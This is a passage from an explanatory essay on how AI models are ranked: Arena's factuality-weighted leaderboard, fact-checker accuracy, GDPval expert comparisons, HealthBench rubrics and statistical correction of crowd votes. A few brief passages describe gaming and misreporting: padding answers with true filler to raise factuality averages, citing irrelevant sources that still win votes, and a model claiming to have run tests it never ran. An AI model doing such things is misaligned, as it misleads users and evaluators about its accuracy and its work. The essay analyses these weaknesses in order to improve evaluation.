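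4. Average the probabilities for each answer and compare the two averages. The answer with the higher average wins, and a wider gap makes the win more decisive.
5. Fit one rating per model to the votes and the factuality outcomes together, with a weight of 75% on votes and 25% on factuality.

The outcome in step 4 is a number between 0 (a clear loss) and 1 (a clear win):

factuality outcome for A = 1/(1 + e^(−(average_A − average_B)/T))

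T is a constant that determines how much a given gap counts. Arena sets it so that the factuality outcomes vary as much as the human votes do. Most votes are outright wins or losses, so the factuality outcomes have to be fairly extreme too. If 30% of votes were ties, a typical factuality outcome would be about 0.92 or 0.08. A small difference in average truth can therefore count as an almost complete win.

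### The aspirin question as a battle

Suppose the battle is between the two answers to the parent who asked about aspirin for a child with flu. The warm answer makes eight checkable claims. Seven are harmless statements about fever and fluids, which the agents each rate 97% likely to be true. The eighth is that aspirin is safe for the child, which they rate 3% likely, so the average is 85%. The flat answer makes two claims, both rated 97%. With an invented T of 0.05, the warm answer's factuality outcome is 0.09, nearly a complete loss, but the same battle counts as a win in the votes if the parent voted for it.

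Some answers contain nothing to check, and Arena has a rule for each case:

| Checkable claims | Factuality outcome |
|---|---|
| In both answers | Depends on the gap between the averages |
| In one answer, true on the whole | Tie |
| In one answer, false on the whole | Loss for the answer with the claims |
| In neither answer | None; only the vote counts |

If the flat answer were instead "Please ask your pharmacist", it would make no checkable claim. The warm answer would then tie with it despite giving dangerous advice, if "true on the whole" means an average above 50%. The warm answer would have lost if it had said only that aspirin was safe, but its seven harmless sentences raise its average enough for a tie.

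An answer with no checkable claims can't lose the factuality comparison, so a model could score well on factuality by saying very little. Arena accepts this because people rarely vote for empty answers, and votes still make up most of the rating.

If there are only two models and the program averages each part over its own battles, the fitted win rate is the weighted average of the two results. A model that wins 60% of the votes but averages 0.30 on factuality gets 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 30%, or 52.5%. Its lead falls from 70 rating points to 17.

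### Two million claims

By the launch, Arena had checked more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 search battles. At least one answer contained a checkable claim in 76% of the text battles and 88% of the search battles. The average answer made about 5 such claims in text and nearly 10 in search.

The agents judged 87% of the claims in text answers and 89% of those in search answers to be true. These rates apply to single claims. If errors were spread evenly and independently, half of the text answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim, as would about two thirds of the search answers with ten. Errors probably cluster in certain answers, so the real shares are probably lower. Claims were least accurate in legal and government tasks and most accurate in mathematics.

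Arena found only a weak positive correlation between models' vote-based and factuality-based ratings. As the weight on factuality increased, OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell heavily, and most open-weight models also fell. Only OpenAI had improved steadily in both factuality and votes. Google's most factual models were still from the older Gemini 2.5 series. These results cover the models of July 2026, before the releases that led the text ranking in November.

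A model can fall in the combined ranking without being unusually inaccurate. When two measures are only weakly related, the leaders on one are usually closer to the middle on the other. Most of the models that lead on votes would therefore lose points as factuality gained weight, even if they were somewhat more accurate than average. This may explain part of the decline of the popular Claude and Gemini models. Arena's comparison of factuality scores alone is better evidence of accuracy, and in it OpenAI's newest models scored higher than Anthropic's.

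### Who checks the checkers

The reference in this ranking also comes from language models. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, but its announcement doesn't give an error rate for its agents or name the models behind them. The models' names matter because Arena later found that AI judges favour their own responses.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) audited VeriScore, another checker that extracts claims and compares them with web search results. Two of the researchers labelled the same 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of the claims, while the two people matched each other on 78%. On the claims where the two people agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were.

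If Arena's agents made mistakes at the same rates, about a third of the claims counted against models would be well supported. The overall share of true claims would hardly change, but the comparison between models could. VeriScore treats a true claim as false when the search finds no support for it, so a model that writes about obscure subjects would be marked down most. The choice of evidence also affects the comparison. When Amatya and colleagues checked biographies against Wikipedia articles instead of web search results, the share of supported claims fell by about 20 percentage points for models that gave long answers, and the models' ranking changed.

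Arena's system has some advantages over VeriScore, because several agents check each claim and the system can give a claim with little evidence a middling probability instead of counting it as false. But more searching doesn't always produce better verdicts. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), an agent that could search repeatedly made almost nine model calls per claim. Across 714 claims, it fixed 75 errors made by a single pass over the evidence but introduced 86 new ones, a difference that chance could easily explain.

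Calibration can correct agents that are too confident overall, but it doesn't identify the particular claims they got wrong. It also depends on the quality of the human labels. *DeepFact* (2026) points out that recent benchmarks often rely on only one or two experts per example, and that experts make mistakes.

### One fatal error among many true claims

Averaging gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong dose counts as much as a wrong publication date. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, measured how much this hides serious errors. They collected 6,733 questions and had GPT-4o answer each one, then make two altered copies of the answer. One copy left out the most important fact, and the other got it wrong. In an answer about Geronimo's tribe, for example, GPT-4o changed the opening "Apache" to "Sioux" and left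 the rest the same.

The table shows the results for questions with a single correct answer. "Vital" claims are those that a language model labeled essential to answering the question.

| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average truth of all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Average truth of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Answers with at least one false vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |

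Getting the main point wrong lowered the ordinary average by only six percentage points, and leaving it out had no effect. Judging only the vital claims made the wrong answers much easier to detect. But the strictest measure also flagged 45% of the original answers, so it would be an imprecise way to decide a battle. None of the three measures in the table detected the missing facts, because they check only the claims an answer makes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) makes the same criticism and proposes comparing answers with a list of facts from source material, weighted by importance.

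Arena reduces the problem by comparing two answers to the same question and giving small gaps a large effect. With a T of 0.05, a six-point gap would be a clear loss (an outcome of 0.23). But the gap shrinks as the answer gets longer. An answer with three claims, one of them false, averages 67%. Adding five safe, true sentences raises the average to 88% without correcting the false claim.

Models already write such filler. Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims in 36% to 46% of the biographies from each model that answered at length. One of these models had been trained with a reward for supported claims, whether or not they were relevant. Its share was at the low end of the range, so there is no sign that the reward taught it to add filler. That could change if developers start competing for places in a factuality ranking.

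The ranking also leaves out false statements about the conversation, because Arena checks only facts about the world. If a model says it ran all the tests on a program when it ran none, the fact-check doesn't count that as an error.

### Why a quarter

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains the 25% weight as a compromise. The company thinks it is high enough to keep inaccurate models away from the top, and that a higher weight would give too much influence to fact-checks that are "very pedantic". The explanation does not tie the figure to a measured harm or benefit, and visitors could not change the weight at launch.

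The leading models are so close that the weight given to factuality can decide which comes first. A seven-point lead, like the one at the top of the text ranking in November 2026, corresponds to winning 51% of votes. With a weight of 25%, the leader would lose first place if its average factuality outcome against its rival fell below 0.47. With a weight of 10%, the threshold would be 0.41.

The weighted sum also lets a model offset false claims by being more popular. A model that averages 0.30 on factuality against a rival needs only 57% of the votes to tie. This is reasonable if the errors are trivial and the answers are otherwise better. It makes less sense if the false claims won the votes, because the same sentences then raise one part of the model's rating while lowering the other.

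### Citations that don't support the claim

In *Search Arena*, an earlier study of Arena's search ranking, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked at whether voters reward signs of accuracy without checking them. They collected 12,652 votes on answers from models that can search the web and cite their sources, then added the number of citations to the Bradley–Terry model, as style control does with length. Answers with more citations won more often (coefficient 0.209). Between two equally strong models, an answer with one standard deviation more citations would win about 55% of the time.

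The researchers then checked whether the cited pages supported the claims attached to them. They retrieved more than 20,000 web documents from about 780 conversations and had a Gemini model label each claim-source pair as supporting, irrelevant or contradictory, and people checked some of the labels. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Contradictory citations had no significant effect.

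This fits the idea that voters notice links but rarely open them, but the analysis can't show that the irrelevant citations caused the wins. Broader answers tend to contain more citations of every kind, and voters may have preferred the breadth. Some of the "irrelevant" sources were also close to the topic, or the model had inferred slightly more than the page said. A better test would be to replace the good links in a set of answers with useless ones, and Miroyan and colleagues call for controlled experiments.

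Answers that cited technology sites, blogs or social media did slightly better with voters, while those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse. Voters don't necessarily distrust encyclopedias, but may sometimes want more current information. In one example, a user who asked about sports news preferred an answer based on an up-to-date news report to one based on a Wikipedia article.

### Charts against correct statistics

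Presentation is part of the work in data analysis, and checking a result can take as much skill as producing it. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where people submit their own data and compare two complete reports without knowing which models wrote them. The platform collected 2,038 votes from 779 users. Reports with more figures won more often, even after the researchers adjusted for the models, report length and other features. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of figures went with 68% higher odds of winning.

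Sun and colleagues also had three AI judges assess 500 of the comparisons. In 37 of them, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct.

| Evaluator | Chose the more correct report |
|---|---|
| Users | 40.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 67.6% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 78.4% |

In one case, a user preferred a report on survival times that all three judges had rejected. Two judges favoured the other report partly because it didn't treat a non-significant difference as proof that the groups were the same. This is a common mistake that a reader without statistical training could easily miss.

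The comparison is weaker than it looks because the AI judges themselves decided which report was more correct, so they could be expected to choose that report more often than anyone else. No statistician checked whether they were right. The users' percentage also comes from only 15 of 37 choices, with a 95% interval from about 25% to 56%. That range is compatible with users ignoring correctness entirely when it conflicted with the figures, but also with users slightly preferring correct reports. The study provides stronger evidence that people and AI judges choose differently. They agreed on only about two thirds of the 500 comparisons, and the judges' rankings of the twelve models correlated with the users' ranking at just 0.46 to 0.64.

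### Surge AI's 500 votes

Surge AI, a competitor of Arena that sells expert annotation to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one of its examples, the winning answer equated the size of a 9-inch round cake pan with that of a 9-by-13-inch rectangular pan, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning answer put a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene.

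Such examples prove that false answers sometimes win, but they don't show how often. Surge doesn't explain how it chose the 500 votes, who reviewed them, whether the reviewers knew the result or how it counted ties. Its 52% disagreement rate is also far higher than the rates in other checks. Experts disagreed with 17% to 27% of the votes in the check by Chiang and colleagues, and with 32% in a check of 100 Search Arena votes that left out ties. If Surge also left out ties, its voters did slightly worse than a coin flip. A sample of difficult or suspicious votes could produce that result, and so could counting every tie as a disagreement. Many of the votes may also have concerned matters of taste, although Surge's headline calls them "wrong".

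Surge also says, without citing a measurement, that voters decide after two seconds. It has a commercial reason to make crowd votes look bad, since it now runs a rival leaderboard called Antidote. According to Surge AI, Antidote's raters are specialists who submit questions from their own work and spend up to several hours on an answer. In one case, raters with a background in pharmacology and neuroscience opened the citations in an answer about dopamine and found real papers that were unrelated to the claims. Voters in the Search Arena study apparently did not penalize this fault.

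Arena has a commercial interest too. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service brings in about $100 million a year. Much of that service's value depends on people trusting Arena's votes.

### What voters know that a fact-checker doesn't

The best argument for votes is that most prompts require more than true statements. Factual lookups made up only 19.3% of the prompts in Search Arena, even though people went there to use models with web access. Other users wanted recommendations, analysis or help with a problem. Users also know what they meant by their prompts, while experts have to guess. Wrong guesses may explain some of the 32% disagreement between experts and users.

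A ranking based on factuality alone would also reward models for being unhelpful, because an answer with no claims is perfectly factual but, as Arena says, "completely useless". Arena also compares a long, informative answer in which 90% of the claims are true with a very short one in which all of them are. Most people would choose the long one unless the stakes were extremely high.

There is some evidence that voters recognise better information. Miroyan and colleagues entered the same Gemini model in Arena's ordinary text ranking with and without web search, and hid the citations so that links could not influence voters. Neither version was clearly ahead across their 544 battles, but voters preferred the one with search on factual lookups (p = 0.012). The researchers tested several kinds of prompt, so this result could still be chance. Searching also tends to add exact dates, names and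 figures, which may impress voters who don't verify them.

Voters can judge relevance better than truth because they know what they asked but often don't know the answer. The two are hard to separate in practice, since an answer that seems useful may stop being useful once the reader learns it is false. In DSArena, users who explained their vote said the winning report was "more accurate" in 48.5% of cases. Accuracy clearly mattered to them, but nobody has checked how often they judged it correctly.

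## Experts comparing finished professional work in GDPval

GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI published in 2025, asks professionals to compare a model's work with another professional's. The judges know the subject and spend over an hour on each comparison, so the common objections that crowd voters lack expertise and judge too quickly don't apply. But the expert labels are themselves pairwise preferences, and when two experts disagree, there is no verified answer to show which is right.

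### From a work request to a win rate

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose about five occupations with the highest total pay among those done mostly on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations range from software developers to audio technicians.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks modelled on their own work. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a finished deliverable by a professional. For one task, the deliverable is a one-page stage plan for a touring band that shows every microphone and monitor speaker and includes numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The average task takes a professional about seven hours. At least three reviewers checked each task.

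The published results cover 220 of these tasks, five per occupation. OpenAI calls them the "gold subset", although the reference for each task is one person's work, not a verified answer. The comparison works as follows:

1. A model receives the request and files and produces three separate deliverables.
2. Other professionals from the same occupation receive the request, the files and the unlabelled deliverables. They rank the deliverables and explain their ranking in writing.
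3. Three professionals judge each of the model's deliverables against the human one, which gives nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model.
4. Each comparison scores 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie.

At more than an hour each, 1,980 comparisons take roughly 2,000 hours of expert time for a single model.

The blinding was imperfect. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally named itself. An expert who recognised work as AI-generated could have rated it higher or lower for that reason.

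OpenAI's headline figure is the share of "wins or ties", which counts a tie as a full success for the model. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 15% and loses 45% would score 55% on this measure, although it loses more often than it wins. If each tie counted as half a win, its score would be 47.5%.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

In the original paper, experts rated work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as better than or as good as the professional's in just under half of comparisons. The later figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*.

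| Date | Model | Wins or ties against the professional |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| | GPT-5.5 Pro | 82.3% |
| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |

By April 2026, experts preferred the professional's work to GPT-5.5's in only 15.1% of comparisons. A fixed human baseline is less useful at this level because models then differ mostly in how far they surpass it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, its table of results for professional work did not include GDPval.

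Patwardhan and colleagues suggested replacing the human deliverables with those of increasingly strong models. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* goes further by comparing models with one another on GDPval tasks. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 1866 ± 26 points, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 ± 25 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856 ± 27, so the order of the top three is uncertain. These ratings can't show how any of the models compares with a professional. Artificial Analysis describes the comparisons as blind but doesn't say whether people or AI judges make them.

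OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) also provides some evidence on whether GDPval predicts what happens in workplaces. Departments where GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift faster towards frontier models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, the 95% interval runs from about −0.14 to 0.69, so there may be no relationship.

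### What 71% agreement implies

Patwardhan and colleagues count two identical verdicts as full agreement, a tie paired with a win or loss as half agreement, and opposite winners as no agreement. On this measure, agreement between experts averaged 70.8%. Agreement between experts and an automated grader based on GPT-5 averaged 65.7%, and was lower on work by OpenAI's stronger models.

Both percentages include agreement by chance. GPT-4o beat the professional only 12.5% of the time, so two graders who picked winners at random in that proportion would agree on 78% of its comparisons. For the five models whose rates appear in the paper, chance agreement averages about 59% if we ignore ties. That gives a kappa of roughly 0.3 between experts and 0.17 between the experts and the automated grader. By this rough estimate, the grader's agreement with experts beyond chance is little more than half of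 the experts' agreement with each other, although the paper describes the grader as only five points behind.

For a single verdict, 70.8% agreement has at least two possible explanations. Suppose every comparison has a winner that most experts would choose, and each expert chooses it with the same probability q. Two experts agree if both choose it or neither does:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

This makes q about 0.82, so one expert would disagree with the prevailing view 18% of the time, and the majority of three experts would disagree with it 8% of the time.

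Alternatively, all experts might agree on 42% of comparisons and be evenly divided on the other 58%. Two experts would then agree on all of the first group and about half of the second, which also gives about 71% agreement. But the verdict on more than half the comparisons would depend on who judged them, and adding experts would not produce a stable majority.

Three graders per deliverable aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. Both predict a split vote on 44% of deliverables, because with three votes and no ties, the share of split votes is always 1.5 times the rate at which pairs of graders disagree. Adding a fourth grader would help, because the first explanation predicts a two–two split on 13% of deliverables and the second predicts one on 22%.

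A win rate over 220 tasks is much more dependable than a single verdict. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, a win rate near 50% would have a margin of error of ± 2.2 percentage points. But the nine comparisons on each task share the same request and human deliverable, so they aren't independent. If the other eight added no information to the first, the margin would be ± 6.6 points. The real margin lies between these two figures, so GPT-5.5's lead of 1.9 points over GPT-5.4 is weak evidence that it is better, assuming OpenAI used the same tasks and a similar number of graders.

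Like careless votes, random disagreement among experts pulls win rates towards 50%. If each expert matches the prevailing view 82% of the time, a model that would win 40% of comparisons under that view will win about 44%, which is still less than half.

### Why models lost

Patwardhan and colleagues used the experts' written explanations to sort the losses by cause. The most common cause for Claude, Gemini and Grok was not following the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't provide it. GPT-5 followed instructions best and lost mainly because of formatting errors. They assigned each loss only one cause, so the results don't show how often a wrong figure and a bad layout occurred together.

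Appearance affected the experts' choices. Claude Opus 4.1 came first overall and was strongest on layout and visual presentation, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. In another test, the researchers told GPT-5 to turn its pages into images and inspect them before submitting. Black squares, which had appeared in over half of its PDFs, disappeared, and the share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. Its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The researchers had also told the model to check its work for correctness and avoid wordiness, so better formatting may not account for the whole gain.

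Experts can be right to consider format here, since a manager would send back a slide with its text cut off. But an expert might also choose the more elegant of two correct spreadsheets, or overlook a wrong total in a good-looking one. To measure this bias, researchers would need to give experts the same content in two layouts, or put known errors in the better-looking version.

The researchers also asked other experts to rate the GPT-5 deliverables that had lost. About 48% of the ratings were "acceptable but subpar", and 29% were bad or catastrophic, including about 3% catastrophic. In the remaining 23%, the expert judged GPT-5's work to be better after all. Giving this last answer meant explicitly overruling a colleague, so some experts may have held back.

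These ratings show differences among the losing deliverables that a preference leaves out. Nearly half were usable, while about 3% could have done serious harm, for example by giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, so that 3% is roughly 2% of all its deliverables. The analysis did not cover the deliverables that won, so it would have missed any dangerous errors in those.

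### Mistakes, standards and taste

Suppose two accountants compare the same pair of budgets and choose different winners. The first may have made a mistake, such as missing that one budget counts the rent twice, and would probably change the verdict after seeing the duplicate line. Or they may be applying different standards. Both may have noticed that one budget lacks a reserve for unpaid invoices, which the first considers essential and the second considers optional in a small company. The client could settle this by saying which standard applies. If the budgets differ only in whether the summary is a chart or a paragraph, the disagreement may be a matter of taste, with nothing to correct.

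Experts can therefore provide a gold-standard label when their disagreements are mistakes that they can find and correct. When they apply different standards, a label is correct only relative to one of those standards. When they differ in taste, an evaluator can report only how many people prefer each option. GDPval's 70.8% agreement rate does not separate these three causes of disagreement, because Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the reasons for losses but not the reasons graders disagreed. Agreement is also low among professional translators and MultiPref's experts.

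Asking experts for their criteria does not necessarily make their judgments easier to predict. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) studied nine specialists in language technology and IT who had scored business proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness. The researchers adjusted a small language model to imitate each specialist, first using only a description of the person's background and then adding the person's stated criteria. With the criteria, the model matched the specialist's scores less often in seven cases, equally often in one and more often in one.

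The experts may rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. They also wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalising their scores. But the model was small and had few examples to learn from, so its limitations could explain the failure instead.

Some disagreement between experts may come from each expert's own inconsistency. When Lin and colleagues had specialists rescore some proposals about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The paper doesn't say how many scores there were, but all three percentages are multiples of one eighth, so there may have been as few as eight. A larger repeat test would be valuable, because we can't expect two experts to agree with each other more closely than each agrees with their own earlier scores.

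Creative writing is the clearest case with no verified answer. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, trained writers and AI models wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Trained readers strongly preferred the human passages until the models had further training on each author's books. Even then, general readers favoured the AI passages by a wider margin than trained readers did.

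AI-detection software flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of those written after the further training, which is consistent with the training having removed clichés the trained readers disliked. The trained readers agreed with one another relatively closely, which suggests that they shared a standard learned in writing programmes, not just individual tastes. A publisher of literary fiction might want to apply that standard, but it doesn't make the general readers' preference wrong.

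### Rubrics written by physicians

With a rubric, experts set the standard before anyone grades an answer. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has rubrics for 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries contributed to it, according to OpenAI Forum's *Introducing HealthBench*. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, and the grader decides only whether the answer meets it.

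A rubric for the parent's question about aspirin might award 10 points for warning against the drug, 5 for naming a safer one and 4 for saying when to call a doctor, and deduct 10 for recommending aspirin. The flat answer would get 15 points and the warm one −10, regardless of tone.

In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 grades in which 186 physicians judged whether an answer met a criterion. Nearly every item had two grades, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of items. They marked 77% of criteria as met overall, so chance would produce about 65% agreement, and the kappa is roughly 0.36. That is only a little above the estimate for GDPval, although judging one yes-or-no criterion seems much easier than comparing two finished pieces of work.

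HealthBench measures its graders with macro-F1, which gives "met" and "not met" equal weight. The F1 score for each label combines how often the grader was right when it used that label with the share of the label's true cases it found. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time here, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44.

GPT-4.1, which grades HealthBench answers, scored 0.709 against the physicians' labels. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the theme. The model therefore matches a physician's grade about as well as another physician does. As with GPT-4 on MT-Bench, this doesn't make its judgement as good as a person's.

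Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that some physicians were stricter than others. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in grades, and removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explained another 15.8%. The researchers treat the remaining 81.8% as case-specific variation and emphasise how much of the disagreement is unexplained, but this remainder also includes real differences between good and bad answers, on which both physicians may agree. Based on a rough calculation from the disagreement rate, about 60% of the total variation comes from disagreement over the same item.

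Missing information mattered more than medical uncertainty:

| Type of question | Items on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Real medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

If a parent doesn't mention a child's age, one physician may imagine a toddler and another a teenager, and both may grade sensibly for the patient they imagined. Better questions could prevent some of this disagreement, but the type of question explained only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. GDPval's graders considered 89% of its tasks well specified but still often disagreed.

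Other rubrics have produced closer agreement. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians each made 82,500 decisions about the same answers from 11 models. Their agreement, measured by macro-F1, averaged 0.772 and ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model. The questions and criteria differ from HealthBench's, so the higher figures don't show that these physicians were more careful.

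*HealthBench Professional*, a successor for clinicians' own work, has at least three physicians write and revise each rubric in three phases. This should remove some mistakes and unclear criteria before grading begins. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 63.4% for that model, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 56.4% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI adjusts these scores for length, which is sensible because a longer answer has more chances to meet criteria that earn points.

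### What a rubric leaves out

Rubric criteria cover only what their writers expected. An answer about the child with flu gets full marks on the example rubric if it warns against aspirin, names paracetamol and says when to call a doctor, even if it gives ten times the safe dose of paracetamol. A physician comparing two answers can penalise that error if they notice it, even if they hadn't predicted it.

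A legal benchmark described by Artificial Analysis addresses this weakness. A panel of three judges checks each document against a list of criteria, and a separate check compares it with the source files to catch serious errors that the criteria can miss. A document that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

A rubric that is right in one country can also be wrong in another. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), clinicians adapted HealthBench criteria to Japan, an approach that treats the differences as reflecting different standards, not errors in the original. The same clinicians also supplied the reference grades. Because they knew what each criterion was supposed to mean, physicians who had only the final wording might agree with those grades less often.

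GDPval's comparisons also capture qualities that are hard to specify in advance, because a professional can weigh everything they notice in the two deliverables. An evaluator who also collected rubric scores for the same work could easily find and examine deliverables that win the comparison but fail a critical criterion.

### Keeping the split instead of taking a majority

Evaluators usually reduce several expert verdicts to one label. If six of ten physicians say an answer meets a criterion, the majority label is "met", just as it would be if all ten had said so. An AI grader that answers "not met" is marked wrong in both cases, even though it agrees with four physicians in the first. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full set of grades so that evaluators can separate real errors from agreement with a minority. In HealthBench, 94.1% of items have only two graders, so there is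 no majority when they disagree.

*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of medical cases, uses this idea in its scoring. It checks whether a model gives the same answer as physicians when they agree, and how well its uncertainty matches theirs when a case is ambiguous. Lin and colleagues similarly propose that, for subjective work, a system should present several plausible expert judgements instead of one score.

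The drawback is that a minority may be wrong. If four of ten physicians overlook a dangerous drug interaction, a model shouldn't get credit for reproducing their share of the vote. Evaluators therefore need to collect experts' reasons as well as their verdicts, and let them revise their verdicts after seeing the evidence. They also need many more graders than most projects can afford. With ten physicians, an observed 60% share has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points either way, so a six–four split is compatible with a clear majority on either side.

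## Correcting many votes with a few expert labels

Judging one model's work in GDPval takes roughly 2,000 hours of expert time, while Arena's users cast thousands of votes for free. An evaluator who can pay for only a few hundred expert labels can use them to correct the crowd's votes. Experts judge a random sample of the pairs that the crowd has judged, and the average difference between the crowd's verdicts and the experts' estimates the crowd's error. The evaluator can then subtract that error from the result for all the votes.

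Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a general method in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. Anastasios Angelopoulos is now Arena's chief executive. The "predictions" in the title are the more plentiful labels, which came from a machine-learning system in the paper's examples. One example estimates the share of galaxies that are spiral, using a classifier's predictions for more than a million telescope images and human labels for a small part of them. For a simple average, the formula is the difference estimator, which survey statisticians already knew.

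### The gap on the shared pairs

A verdict counts as 1 if the judge prefers model A and 0 if the judge prefers model B. The estimator is then:

corrected win rate = crowd win rate on all pairs + average of (expert verdict − crowd verdict) on the shared pairs

Suppose A wins 58% of 10,000 crowd votes, and experts judge 400 of those pairs, drawn at random. On the 400 pairs, the crowd prefers A 59% of the time and the experts 52%. Subtracting this difference of 7 percentage points from 58% gives a corrected win rate of 51%, which reduces A's lead from 56 rating points to 7.

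The corrected estimate is 51%, a point below the experts' 52%, because the crowd preferred A slightly more often on the shared pairs than on all pairs. This suggests that the sample happened to favor A by about a point.

The variance has two parts:

variance = (variance of the crowd verdicts)/10,000 + (variance of the differences)/400

The first part is tiny, and the second depends on how often the crowd and the experts disagree about individual pairs. The same seven-point gap can come from many disagreements or few. If they disagree on 25% of the shared pairs, the crowd alone prefers A on 64 pairs and the experts alone prefer A on 36. The standard error is then 2.5 points, the same as for 400 expert labels with no votes. If they disagree on only 9%, the split is 32 to 4 and the standard error falls to 1.5 points, which would take about 1,050 expert labels without the votes.

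The 9% case is optimistic because Jha first removed every MultiPref item on which either the experts or the crowdworkers disagreed among themselves. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of the remaining items.

Before the correction, the 95% interval was 58% plus or minus 1 point, which looks like a clear win for A. Afterwards it is 51% plus or minus 5 points at 25% disagreement and plus or minus 3 at 9%, so it is unclear in both cases which model the experts prefer. The seven-point gap is outside the margin of error, so the evaluator can still conclude that the crowd overrates A. Deciding between the models requires more expert labels, because a million more votes would reduce the standard error at 25% disagreement only from 2.52 to 2.48 points.

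### Giving the votes less weight

A crowd that disagrees with experts on a quarter of the pairs still agrees with them on the rest, so its votes should be worth something. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, found a way to use them by adding a weight, λ. For a win rate, their version is:

corrected win rate = expert win rate on the shared pairs + λ × (crowd win rate on all pairs − crowd win rate on the shared pairs)

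With λ = 1 this is the original estimator, and with λ = 0 it ignores the votes. For n shared pairs and N other pairs, the value that minimises the variance is:

λ = covariance of expert and crowd verdicts / ((1 + n/N) × variance of the crowd verdicts)

The covariance measures how much the crowd and expert verdicts vary together. In the example with 25% disagreement, both groups prefer A on 43% of the shared pairs. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would prefer A on 0.59 × 0.52, or 30.7%, of the pairs, so the covariance is 0.43 − 0.307, or 0.123. The variance of the crowd verdicts is 0.59 × 0.41, or 0.242. That gives a λ of about 0.49, a corrected win rate of 51.5% and a standard error of 2.2 points.

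| Disagreement between crowd and experts | λ | Standard error, original version | Standard error, tuned version | Expert labels needed for the same precision without votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.81 | 1.5 points | 1.5 points | about 1,170 |
| 25% | 0.49 | 2.5 points | 2.2 points | about 530 |
| 50% (verdicts unrelated) | 0 | 3.5 points | 2.5 points | 400 |

In the last row, the original version is worse than using no votes, because it adds the crowd's noise to the experts' labels. The tuned version avoids this by setting λ to zero, but its guarantee holds only for large samples. The evaluator has to estimate λ from the shared pairs, and an estimate from 20 pairs would be very unreliable.

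If the crowd disagrees with the experts on 25% of pairs, 10,000 votes save the evaluator about 130 expert labels. That is worthwhile if each label takes an hour and the votes already exist, but expert labels are still the main expense. Disagreement among experts also limits the saving. Two GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time, so even votes as good as a second expert's would contradict the first expert on about 29% of pairs. For evenly matched models, adding the votes would then help only as much as adding about a fifth more expert labels. On SummEval, where the crowd's average scores were nearly unrelated to the experts', the gain would be equivalent to less than 1% more labels.

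### GPT-4 as the cheap judge

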